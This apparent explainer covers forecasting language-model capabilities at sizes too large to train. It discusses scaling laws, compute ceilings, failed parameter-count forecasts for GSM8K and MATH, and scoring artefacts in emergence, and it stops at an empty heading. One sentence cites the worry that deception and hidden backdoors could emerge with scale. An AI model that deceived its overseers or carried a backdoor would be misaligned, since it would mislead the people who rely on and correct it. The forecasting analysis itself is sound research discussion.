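# Forecasting emergent capabilities at model sizes that cannot be trained

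## What it means to forecast a model that nobody can train

Forecasting at untrainable sizes means predicting what a language model could do if it were much larger than any that anyone can build. These forecasts rely on a pattern that researchers described around 2020, in which language models improve along fairly smooth curves as developers make them bigger and give them more text. Developers extend these curves a short way when they plan their next model. Researchers have also extended them by factors of many thousands to argue about what size alone will or will not achieve.

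In 2021, a group at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level math word problems, and tested models of up to 175 billion parameters on it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) extended the trend in the results to estimate that a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest model tested, to solve 80% of the problems. The paper describes this extrapolation as naive. The estimate comes from a straight line through a few points, for one family of models adapted to the task in one way, so it doesn't establish a minimum model size for school mathematics. It also doesn't predict when a model will reach 80%.

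### Size, data, compute and loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, the model processes D tokens of text in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to give the tokens that actually came next a higher probability. Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes.

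N, D and C depend on one another. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations. Running one token forward through the model costs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so about 2N. Working out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N per token, and for a whole run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

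The formula gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It leaves out some smaller computations and holds for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

Loss, L, measures how badly a model predicts. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.7 means that the right token received a probability of about 18%, in the geometric average. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss, or sometimes accuracy on a task, as a function of N, D or C. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with this one:

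L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. It should equal the entropy of the text (its irreducible randomness). A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens, in a limited number of steps. A and B set how large the two penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants are estimated by fitting the formula.

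Because the terms add, making a model a thousand times larger and training it on the same text shrinks A/N^α but leaves the data penalty unchanged. Each compute budget therefore has a best split between parameters and tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It beat Gopher, which had four times the parameters and had used the same compute. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended using ten times the compute to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the tokens.

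A model's recipe is everything about it except its scale, including the architecture, the mix of data, the training method and the way users prompt it. The five constants are specific to a recipe, so a developer who changes the recipe has to fit them again. This need to refit causes many problems discussed later.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it can add numbers or write a working program. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the standard account of such changes, defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Performance stays at the level of random guessing until scale reaches some threshold, then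 rises well above chance. On a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, and then scores jumped at 13 billion parameters.

Extrapolation can fail when every model a researcher can measure scores at chance on a task. The fitted line is flat, so it predicts chance performance at any size. But the data would look the same whether a model three times larger could do the task or no model ever could.

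Developers have misread such a line in their own models. GPT-3, even at its full size, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a different design. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same broad type, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute. PaLM scored above chance without the redesign.

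Using loss instead of accuracy helps only partly. On six emergent tasks, Wei and colleagues found that loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose accuracy was still flat, but they could not use it to predict the scale at which accuracy would start rising sharply. Researchers dispute how much of these jumps comes from the scoring and how much from the models. Wei and colleagues also point out that an ability can emerge and then level off below the desired level.

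### What puts a size out of reach

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10^16 parameters needs 2 × 10^17 training tokens. Training it would take 1.2 × 10^34 FLOP by the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

The largest training run on public record is far smaller. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the resources behind AI, the largest as of September 2026 was still Grok 4's, at approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 in 2025. The true maximum may well be higher, since developers disclose little and Epoch AI has had to infer compute for some models from benchmark scores. But the example requires 24 million times as much compute as Grok 4, and no secret run could plausibly be that large.

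Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* gives a central estimate of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP for the largest training run possible by 2030, some 400 times the training compute of Grok 4. The study estimates a separate ceiling for each physical constraint. The last column of the table below compares the example with the top of each range.

| Constraint | What Epoch AI expects to be available by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) | The example exceeds this by |
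|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 40,000 times |
| Power across a US network of data centres | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 6,000 times |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million equivalents of Nvidia's H100 | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2,400 times |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 60 times |
| Communication delay | networks like those of 2024 | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 120 times |

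Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit and chips the second. The limit on data looks fairly high in this table, but only at the top of a very wide range that counts images, video and repeated passes over the same text. The Chinese company Meituan trained its LongCat-2.0 on over 35 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. The example needs nearly 6,000 times that.

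The delay constraint is the least familiar, and money does not easily remove it. Training is partly serial, because each batch of text has to pass through the model's layers in order and back again before the parameters change and the next batch can start. A developer with more chips can split each step into smaller pieces, but the chips must keep exchanging results, and signals take just as long to travel however small the pieces are. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but only up to a critical size, beyond which extra text per step brings little extra progress. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled these limits for a three-month run. With the technology of the time, chips begin to sit idle above about 10^28 FLOP, and runs above about 10^31 are infeasible even if the developer accepts the idle time. Better connections might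 raise the limit by two orders of magnitude, which would still leave the example out of reach by a factor of about ten. To go further, they suggest much bigger batches and wider, shallower models, but think both may prove difficult.

Their result is theoretical, and they say that testing it would take millions of chips. Current engineering does not contradict it. Nvidia tripled a cluster to 12,288 of its GB300 chips and lost under 2% in efficiency, partly by sending data while the chips were still calculating, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026). But a cluster of that size is far below the scale at which the model predicts trouble.

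Nvidia's cluster sustained 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second, and at that rate the example would take 29 million years. Chips and training methods keep improving, so Epoch AI estimates that a run longer than about nine months would do worse than one that starts later with better tools. Finishing the example in nine months would take about 5 × 10^26 operations per second, or as much each second as training Grok 4 took in total. That would require roughly 480 billion GB300 chips. Colossus 2, a very large existing site, has 550,000 chips of that generation, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

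Cost is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that a frontier model in 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment if current trends continue. If that is the price of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the example would cost at least six quadrillion dollars, many times what the world economy produces in a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic, one of the largest buyers, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

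Calling a model "untrainable" is still a judgement about a particular period. Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would grow by a factor of 24 million in a little over ten years. Growth seems unlikely to continue at that rate for so long, because computing power per dollar improves by only about 1.35 times a year, on Epoch AI's figures. Cheaper hardware would therefore supply a factor of about 24 over those ten years, and spending would have to rise a millionfold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats continued growth as feasible up to 2030, barring a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation or a shortage of chips or energy. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, forecasts an earlier slowdown, with compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Under either forecast, training compute would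 not get near 10^34 soon.

### How little a parameter count settles

All of this depended on the 20 tokens per parameter, and Cobbe and colleagues never mentioned 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla did not exist yet. Their models came from the GPT-3 family, whose developers used the same 300 billion tokens at every size. Somebody who kept to that recipe and raised only N to 10^16 would spend 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, about 36 times Grok 4 and well inside what Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030. Under the split that Kaplan and colleagues recommended, which was the accepted advice in 2021, the same model would take on the order of 10^13 tokens and 6 × 10^29 FLOP. (That pushes their formulas too far. They expected their own laws to fail at around 10^12 parameters, give or take a factor of ten.)

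So estimates of the compute needed to train a model with this one parameter count differ by a factor of more than half a million, and the lowest estimate is within reach. But it assumes a very strange model, with one token of training text for every 33,000 parameters. Under the loss law, that model's data penalty would be no smaller than GPT-3's, so there is little reason to expect the straight line to continue to that size.

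Sparse models further weaken the link between parameter count and training compute. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only one or a few of them. In the simplified version that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph analyse, each token uses one expert, so compute falls by a factor equal to the number of experts compared with a dense model of the same size. With 100 experts, a developer gets 100 times the parameters for the same arithmetic. This is how Google's Switch Transformer had 1.7 trillion parameters in 2021, ten times as many as GPT-3, without ten times the training. Recommender systems, the programs that choose the next video or advertisement, are even sparser. Their developers have reported trillions of parameters, but most of these are in lookup tables with a row for each user or item, and each training example uses only a few rows.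 Someone may therefore one day train a model with 10^16 parameters that has no bearing on Cobbe and colleagues' estimate.

Compute is a better measure of scale, but it does not predict capability well on its own either. Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any model before it, yet reviewers did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect that it lacked its competitors' improvements in method.

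### Three claims that sound alike

People who quote a figure like 10^16 parameters tend to slide between three different assertions.

A fixed-recipe claim is a prediction of what would happen if someone took a given recipe and increased only its scale. The prediction is conditional on that recipe, so success with a different one does not refute it. The only direct test short of training the full-size model is to use the same recipe to train models of intermediate size and check whether the results stay on the predicted curve.

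A necessity claim says that no model below a certain size can do the task. This is a much stronger claim because it covers every training recipe, including those nobody has invented, and a single small model can refute it. Such claims have a poor record. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters and less training compute than either did better than chance. They suggest that better data and architectural differences may explain this. Similarly, one group found that training a model to follow written instructions worked only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Wei and colleagues write that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property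 of the ability".

An arrival claim gives a date, so a forecaster who starts from a fixed-recipe estimate also has to estimate how fast compute will grow and how fast recipes will improve. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms are worth a threefold increase in compute each year, with a range from two to six. Researchers count both kinds of progress together as effective compute, which is the compute that an older recipe would have needed to match a newer model. If compute also kept growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow by the factor of 24 million in five to seven and a half years, instead of the more than ten needed without better recipes. This assumes that recipes improve on the task in question at the average rate, but somebody may find a trick that suits the task particularly well.

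Cobbe and colleagues made a fixed-recipe claim, but they wrote that 10^16 parameters "would be required". A reader who sees that phrase out of context will think that a model needs that many parameters whatever the recipe, and quite possibly that the capability is far off.

Different uses of such forecasts need different claims. A fixed-recipe claim was enough for Cobbe and colleagues, who wanted to show that scale alone would not suffice, as a reason to look for methods that scale better. They also compared recipes and found that training a second model to check the first one's answers helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Similar comparisons between older and newer models measure algorithmic progress. Forecasters who want to bound the compute that a transformative system would need, and therefore its date, have to get from a fixed-recipe claim to an arrival claim, which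 adds all the uncertainty about future recipes. Forecasts can also serve as warnings, since Wei and colleagues note that risks, possibly including inadvertent deception and hidden backdoors, could emerge with scale just as abilities do. A warning is most useful while the behaviour is still absent from every model that anyone can test, but at that point the curve is flat and there is no trend to extrapolate.

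## Published forecasts of required model size, and what happened

Two forecasts from 2021 estimated the model size needed to reach target scores in mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues put it at 10^16 parameters, and the other forecast, for harder problems, put it at 10^35. Models with a tiny fraction of those parameters have since passed both target scores. Whether the forecasts were wrong depends on how one interprets them. A third forecast, from 2020, extrapolated GPT-3's scores on many tasks at once and has held up fairly well over the short range that anyone has been able to check.

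### 10^35 parameters for competition problems

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each problem has one final answer, such as a fraction, which a program can compare with the model's. The problems are hard for people too. Six university students had an hour to try 20 of them without a calculator. One who does not like mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

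Hendrycks and colleagues used four sizes of GPT-2 in their main experiments. They first trained each model on AMPS, a 23-gigabyte collection of exercises taken from Khan Academy or generated with scripts, and then on the MATH training problems. At test time the models had to give the answer without writing out any steps. The scores were 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters, 6.2% with 0.3 billion, 6.4% with 0.7 billion and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. Assuming a log-linear trend, they wrote, a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, the score of a student who does not like mathematics.

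Log-linear means that every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points to the score. The reconstruction below arrives at Hendrycks and colleagues' figure, but it is not their own calculation. The largest GPT-2 model had 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, or 1.176 tenfold increases (the base-10 logarithm of 15), and it scored 1.5 points higher.

Gain per tenfold increase: 1.5 / 1.176 ≈ 1.28 points

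Tenfold increases needed: (40 − 6.9) / 1.28 ≈ 26

Parameters: 1.5 × 10^9 × 10^26 ≈ 10^35

This line uses only the smallest and largest models. A least-squares line fitted to all four scores rises slightly more slowly, at 1.22 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and reaches 40% at about 2.5 × 10^36 parameters. This routine choice of how to draw the line changes the forecast by a factor of more than ten. The other uncertainties are much larger, because the data cover little more than one tenfold increase and the forecast extends them by 26 more.

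Chance in the choice of test problems matters much more. With 5,000 problems, a score near 6% has a standard error of about a third of a percentage point, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is up to about half a point. The same calculation would give about 10^29 parameters if the true gain from the smallest model to the largest were 2 points instead of 1.5, and about 10^48 if it were 1 point.

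The forecast also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Accuracy cannot rise in a straight line forever because it stops at 100%, and on many tasks it follows an S-curve that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. All four GPT-2 models sit near the bottom, where an S-curve is flattest. A standard way to draw an S-curve is to assume that the logarithm of the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) rises in a straight line. Applied to the same two scores, that assumption puts 40% accuracy at about 10^19 parameters, sixteen orders of magnitude below the published figure. A model of that size is still far too large for anyone to train, so the practical conclusion holds, but the number itself does not mean much.

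### Minerva

On 30 June 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues) reported a score of 50.3% for Minerva. Google researchers built Minerva by further training PaLM models of three sizes on scientific papers and on web pages with mathematical notation. They kept the formulas intact when they cleaned the pages.

They also changed how the model answered. The prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, and Minerva wrote out its own working before each answer. To get the best scores, they sampled 256 solutions to each problem (64 for the largest model) and took the most common final answer. This helps because correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

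| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

With voting, the 62-billion-parameter model already scored above 40%, with about 10^24 times fewer parameters than forecast. Scores kept rising afterwards. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the best result by 2025. The question resolved on 1 January 2025 at 94.8%.

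The written working is the most instructive part of the new recipe because Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried it. When they had their largest GPT-2 model write out a solution before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes derailed later steps, and they expected the method to help once models wrote more reliably. It did help larger models, but their scaling trend could not have shown this because they fitted it to small models that didn't use the method.

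Minerva also gained more from size. Between 62 and 540 billion parameters, it gained 6.9 points with voting and 6.0 without, or about 7.4 and 6.4 points per tenfold increase, compared with 1.3 for the GPT-2 models. The new recipe changed the slope of the trend as well as its level, so a forecaster who expected better methods and only moved the old line up by a fixed amount would still have been badly wrong.

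Part of that difference arises because Minerva's scores lie near the middle of the S-curve, where every curve is steep in percentage points. In log-odds, the GPT-2 models gained 0.22 per tenfold increase and Minerva gained only slightly more, 0.30, between its two larger sizes. Minerva's gain of 0.98 from 8 to 62 billion parameters is better evidence, because the largest model received only 26 billion tokens of the extra training, against 109 billion for the middle one. Lewkowycz and colleagues describe the largest model as highly undertrained.

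The table below applies the two-model calculation to other scores on MATH. Only the first figure appears in a paper, and the rest are reconstructions.

| Models used | Curve | Parameters for 40% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 and 1.5 billion | straight line | 10^35 |
| GPT-2, 0.1 and 1.5 billion | S-curve | 10^19 |
| GPT-3 given eight solved examples, 13 and 175 billion | straight line | 10^29 |
| PaLM, 62 and 540 billion | straight line | 2 × 10^18 |
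| Minerva with one solution, 62 and 540 billion | straight line | 5 × 10^12 |

Hendrycks and colleagues included the GPT-3 scores, 3.0% and 5.2%, in the original MATH paper. They also reported that a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, trained on the MATH problems but not on AMPS, did about as well as the smallest GPT-2 model trained on both. They concluded that AMPS was worth a 130-fold increase in model size. Readers therefore had good reason in 2021 to doubt that parameter count was the right quantity to base forecasts on.

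### 10^16 parameters for school problems

The GSM8K trend was steep enough that the forecast extended fewer than five tenfold increases in parameters beyond the largest model, compared with 26 for the MATH forecast. Cobbe and colleagues trained GPT-3 models on about 7,500 school problems, with 20 passes through the set, and took one solution per test problem. The models wrote out their working and could call a calculator. The 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems. A straight line from that result to the forecast 80% at 10^16 parameters rises about 9.5 percentage points per tenfold increase, a slope that is again a reconstruction.

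Cobbe and colleagues also tried to extrapolate from the number of training problems. They found no log-linear trend, and would say only that the 175-billion-parameter model probably needed at least a hundred times more problems to reach 80%. When they had the 6-billion-parameter model give its answer without working, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. At 9.5 points per tenfold increase in model size, this suggests that the choice of method mattered as much as a roughly 40-fold difference in size.

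They proposed using a second model, called a verifier, to check the first model's answers. They trained the first model on the problems for only two passes, because more passes made its solutions too similar, and had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. The verifier then learned to predict which of these had reached the right answer. At test time, the first model wrote 100 new solutions to each problem and the verifier picked one. The verifier's benefit was equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size. If that held all along the trend line, the estimated size needed to reach 80% would drop from 10^16 to about 3 × 10^14 parameters.

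But the factor of 30 varied with the number of training problems and the size of the model. With few training problems, the verifier did not help. It gained more from additional problems than ordinary training did, and larger models needed fewer problems before it helped. So the paper with the 10^16 estimate also contains evidence that another method follows a different trend.

With 540 billion parameters, PaLM solved 56.5% of GSM8K problems without a calculator or training on GSM8K. Extrapolating the earlier trend to that size would have given about 39%. Taking a majority vote over 40 solutions raised PaLM's score to 74.4%, and Minerva reached 78.5%, also by majority vote. In 2023, TinyGSM reached 81.5% with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a verifier of the same size, which together have nearly four million times fewer parameters than the forecast.

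TinyGSM shows that a network of about a billion parameters is large enough to learn whatever the test requires. It does not show that large models are unnecessary, because GPT-3.5, a much more capable model, generated the training problems and their solutions, which are short programs.

### GPT-3's benchmarks

The two mathematics forecasts each cover one test and plot accuracy directly against parameter count. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Finnveden was more careful on both points. He used the published scores of eight GPT-3 models on tasks in eleven categories, including translation, reading comprehension, common sense and arithmetic.

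He did not plot the scores against size because all eight models had trained on the same amount of text. By the scaling laws of the time, this was far more text than was efficient for the small models and barely enough for the largest. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, and a line fitted to accuracy against size would be too flat. Cobbe and colleagues started from models of the same family, so their estimate of 10^16 parameters probably has the same bias and is too high even for their own method.

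Finnveden instead worked in two steps, first plotting accuracy against the logarithm of the loss. He rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best possible score, which he had to guess for some tasks. He then fitted both straight lines and S-curves. He thought the straight lines would be too optimistic above 90%. The S-curves were his median guess, though he suspected they would bend too soon. Arithmetic, unscrambling letters, and a set of questions that people had written to fool language models clearly did not follow straight lines. He drew no straight line for any of these three categories, and no S-curve for the last.

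In the second step, Finnveden used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to work out the model size and amount of text needed to reach a given loss, and then the compute. These formulas contradict each other above about a trillion parameters. One gives the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute, and the other gives the loss for a given model size and amount of text. Above that size, the first formula predicts losses that would take more compute to reach according to the second. Finnveden used the second because he reasoned that a model has to read each token at least once.

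The crucial assumption is that two models with the same loss do equally well on the tasks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on less.

On average, the categories followed a fairly steady trend, which Finnveden extrapolated. He estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute. With naive scaling, he thought models would more likely than not reach them after a 10^5- to 10^6-fold increase in compute, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion in 2020 prices. Allowing for better software and five to ten years of falling hardware prices, he lowered the estimated cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

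Finnveden (2022), in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, made a first check of his earlier extrapolations by adding PaLM to his graph of benchmark performance against loss, without changing the curves. Google had not published a comparable loss, so he inferred one from the model's size and training text. PaLM scored above trend on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tasks. It was on trend for common sense and reading comprehension, and below trend for question answering, sentence completion and pronoun resolution. The average was almost exactly on trend.

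He attached little importance to that average, since it depends on how one weights the tasks. He also pointed out that PaLM came two years after GPT-3 and that its developers claimed some improvements in method. If those improvements were real and PaLM still only just reached the curve, then scale alone contributed less than the curve predicted, and the match may be the result of two errors cancelling.

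In 2023 he added PaLM 2 and GPT-4 and switched to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. That switch alone made the forecast progress faster, because under the newer law a model reaches the same loss with less compute. For PaLM 2 he had to rely on a press leak about its size and training text. Its average score was slightly above or slightly below the trend, depending on how he converted those figures into compute. GPT-4's developers had published scores for only four of his more than twenty benchmarks. It scored above the trend on school science questions, below it on two others and on it for the fourth, so its average was again close to the trend.

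The forecasts have a respectable record, but they have been tested only over relatively small increases in compute. PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Finnveden then refitted the curves to include PaLM before the GPT-4 check, and GPT-4 used roughly eight times as much compute as PaLM, by Epoch AI's estimate. These two increases provide little evidence about his forecast of near-perfect scores, which concerned increases of 100,000 times or more. By the GPT-4 check, benchmark scores were also nearing their maximum, and Finnveden remarked that tests are no longer very informative once models have nearly solved them.

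### What the results refute

Models do not need 10^35 or 10^16 parameters to do these tasks, and probably no one who made the forecasts believed they did. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that large gains at a practical cost would require new algorithms, and Cobbe and colleagues also argued for better methods. Researchers then quickly found such methods, which is closer to a success for the two papers than a failure.

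Both forecasts remain untested as claims about what happens when only model size changes. Nobody seems to have trained ever larger versions of GPT-2 on AMPS, with direct answers only, and there would be little reason to spend the money. The closest available test is PaLM without the extra mathematical training. At 540 billion parameters, the GPT-2 line predicts 10.2%, and PaLM scored 8.8%. But PaLM was not trained on AMPS or the MATH training problems, and at 62 billion parameters it scored 4.4% where the line predicts 9.0%, so the closer match at 540 billion is probably a coincidence.

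A model small enough to train could score exactly what the published straight line predicts and still leave the forecast of 10^35 parameters almost as uncertain as before. At 100 billion parameters, the straight line predicts 9.2% and the S-curve 10.0%, a gap of about twice the standard error of a single score. Yet the two curves differ by sixteen orders of magnitude on the number of parameters needed to reach 40%.

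Neither mathematics paper gave a date. The closest is a remark by Hendrycks and colleagues that, if trends continued, bigger versions of the Transformers of the day would not solve MATH "in the foreseeable future". (The Transformer is the network design behind all of these models.) This prediction has held up less well than the rest of the paper. Minerva was a bigger Transformer trained on more mathematical text, and it used worked examples in the prompt and a majority vote. These changes fell well short of the "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs" that Hendrycks and colleagues thought the field would need, though some would call them new algorithms.

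Finnveden wrote that researchers who cared about these tasks might find much better ways to do them within a few years, and he described his figure for automating simple office work as a very shaky upper bound.

### What human forecasters expected

Jacob Steinhardt helped create the MATH benchmark. In August 2021 his group commissioned forecasts of the best published MATH score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasts came through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high, since the best score at the time was 6.9%.

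The forecasters must have assumed that methods would improve, because on the GPT-2 trend 12.7% would have taken about 5 × 10^13 parameters and 52% more than 10^44. They still underestimated how fast. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the true figure for June 2022, Minerva's 50.3%, lay in the far tail of their distribution.

Minerva appeared on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the best published score would have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have been too optimistic. Because progress on MATH came in one jump, a prediction for a particular date was bound to be either somewhat too high or far too low. Published scores also lagged behind what existing models could do. When Lewkowycz and colleagues gave their prompt to davinci-002, which OpenAI already sold access to, it scored 19.1% without Minerva's extra training.

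Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which made some of their ranges too narrow. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, for a forecast without that restriction, but they still put 50.3% on MATH at around the 75th percentile for 2026, four years after models reached that score. Steinhardt thought that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse still, and recalled being told that MATH was pointless because it was so far out of reach. On a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures, however, progress was slower than the Hypermind forecasters expected.

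The next forecast was more accurate. In July 2022, Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour listing possible improvements to Minerva, and estimated how much each might add. They also looked at past trends and at how often new models appeared. Steinhardt used this work to make a forecast for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reported that the outcome, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics achieved this result.

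He then checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. Most of the improvements on his list had happened, and by roughly the amounts he had guessed. His main omission was that he had estimated the gain from a larger model while holding the training data constant, although developers usually increase both.

Other forecasters adjusted more slowly. In a separate tournament in 2022, generalist forecasters with strong records at first gave a 5% chance that the best score would exceed 55% in 2024. The best score passed 55% a year early. The AI specialists in the same tournament started with a higher estimate, perhaps because more of them had already heard of Minerva.

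Soon after the June 2023 deadline, another group reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could run code. A commenter on Steinhardt's post objected that this should not count, because a computer can solve many of the problems by trying a thousand options, and the human comparison had excluded calculators. Metaculus users' forecasts had become more accurate by then. In July 2022, their median forecast for June 2025 was 88%, about seven points below the score the site recorded six months before that date.

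## Theories of emergence and what each implies for prediction

The two mathematics forecasts extended scores that were already rising, however slowly. When a score is still flat, a forecaster needs a theory of why it will start to rise, because the theory determines what to measure in small models. Researchers have attributed sudden jumps to how they score tests, to thresholds in the loss, to the order in which models learn skills, and to chance variation in training. These explanations overlap, and more than one may hold for the same task.

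### Scoring artefacts

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. If an answer takes k steps and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^k.

| Chance of getting one step right (p) | Score on 10-step answers | Score on 100-step answers |
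|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 0.80 | 11% | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

If a model gets each step right with independent probability p, it solves a 10-step problem with probability p^10. When p rises steadily with model size, the 10-step score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, although nothing sudden has happened inside the models. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.5, a model solves about one 10-step problem in a thousand, so it has an 82% chance of scoring exactly zero on a test of 200 problems.

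Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They first scored the models by the share of exactly correct answers, then rescored the same answers by the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct each one. The jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^k predicts.

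Schaeffer et al. also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had marked there appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option receives the highest probability and 0 otherwise. For LaMDA, whose outputs they could re-score, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities). They also deliberately produced a jump in small image-compression networks. The networks' error fell smoothly with size, but an ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

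If this explanation is right, a forecaster should extrapolate the per-step success rate p and then raise it to the power k, the number of steps. Small models then provide useful data long before their accuracy on the whole task starts to rise. But raising p to a power magnifies any error in it. If the true p at the target size is 0.95 and the extrapolated value is 0.90, the forecast for a 10-step task is 35% instead of 60%. On a 100-step task, extrapolating 0.990 when the true value is 0.995 gives a forecast of 37% instead of 61%.

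The same arithmetic makes the model size needed for long tasks very sensitive to the scaling exponent. A model solves half of all k-step problems when its loss per step is about 0.69/k. If that loss falls as N^−α, a task with ten times as many steps needs 10^(1/α) times as many parameters for the same score. That is a factor of 100 if α is 0.5 and ten billion if α is 0.1. If per-step accuracy p levels off at 0.95 because some errors never go away, the 100-step score cannot exceed about 0.6% at any size.

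Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the steps are not independent. Suppose a model makes no errors on half the problems and gets 80% of the steps right on the other half. Its average p is 0.9, yet it solves 55% of the 10-step problems, not the 35% expected if each step independently had a 0.9 chance of being right. A forecaster therefore also has to know how errors cluster, which may change with model size.

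### Replies to the artefact view

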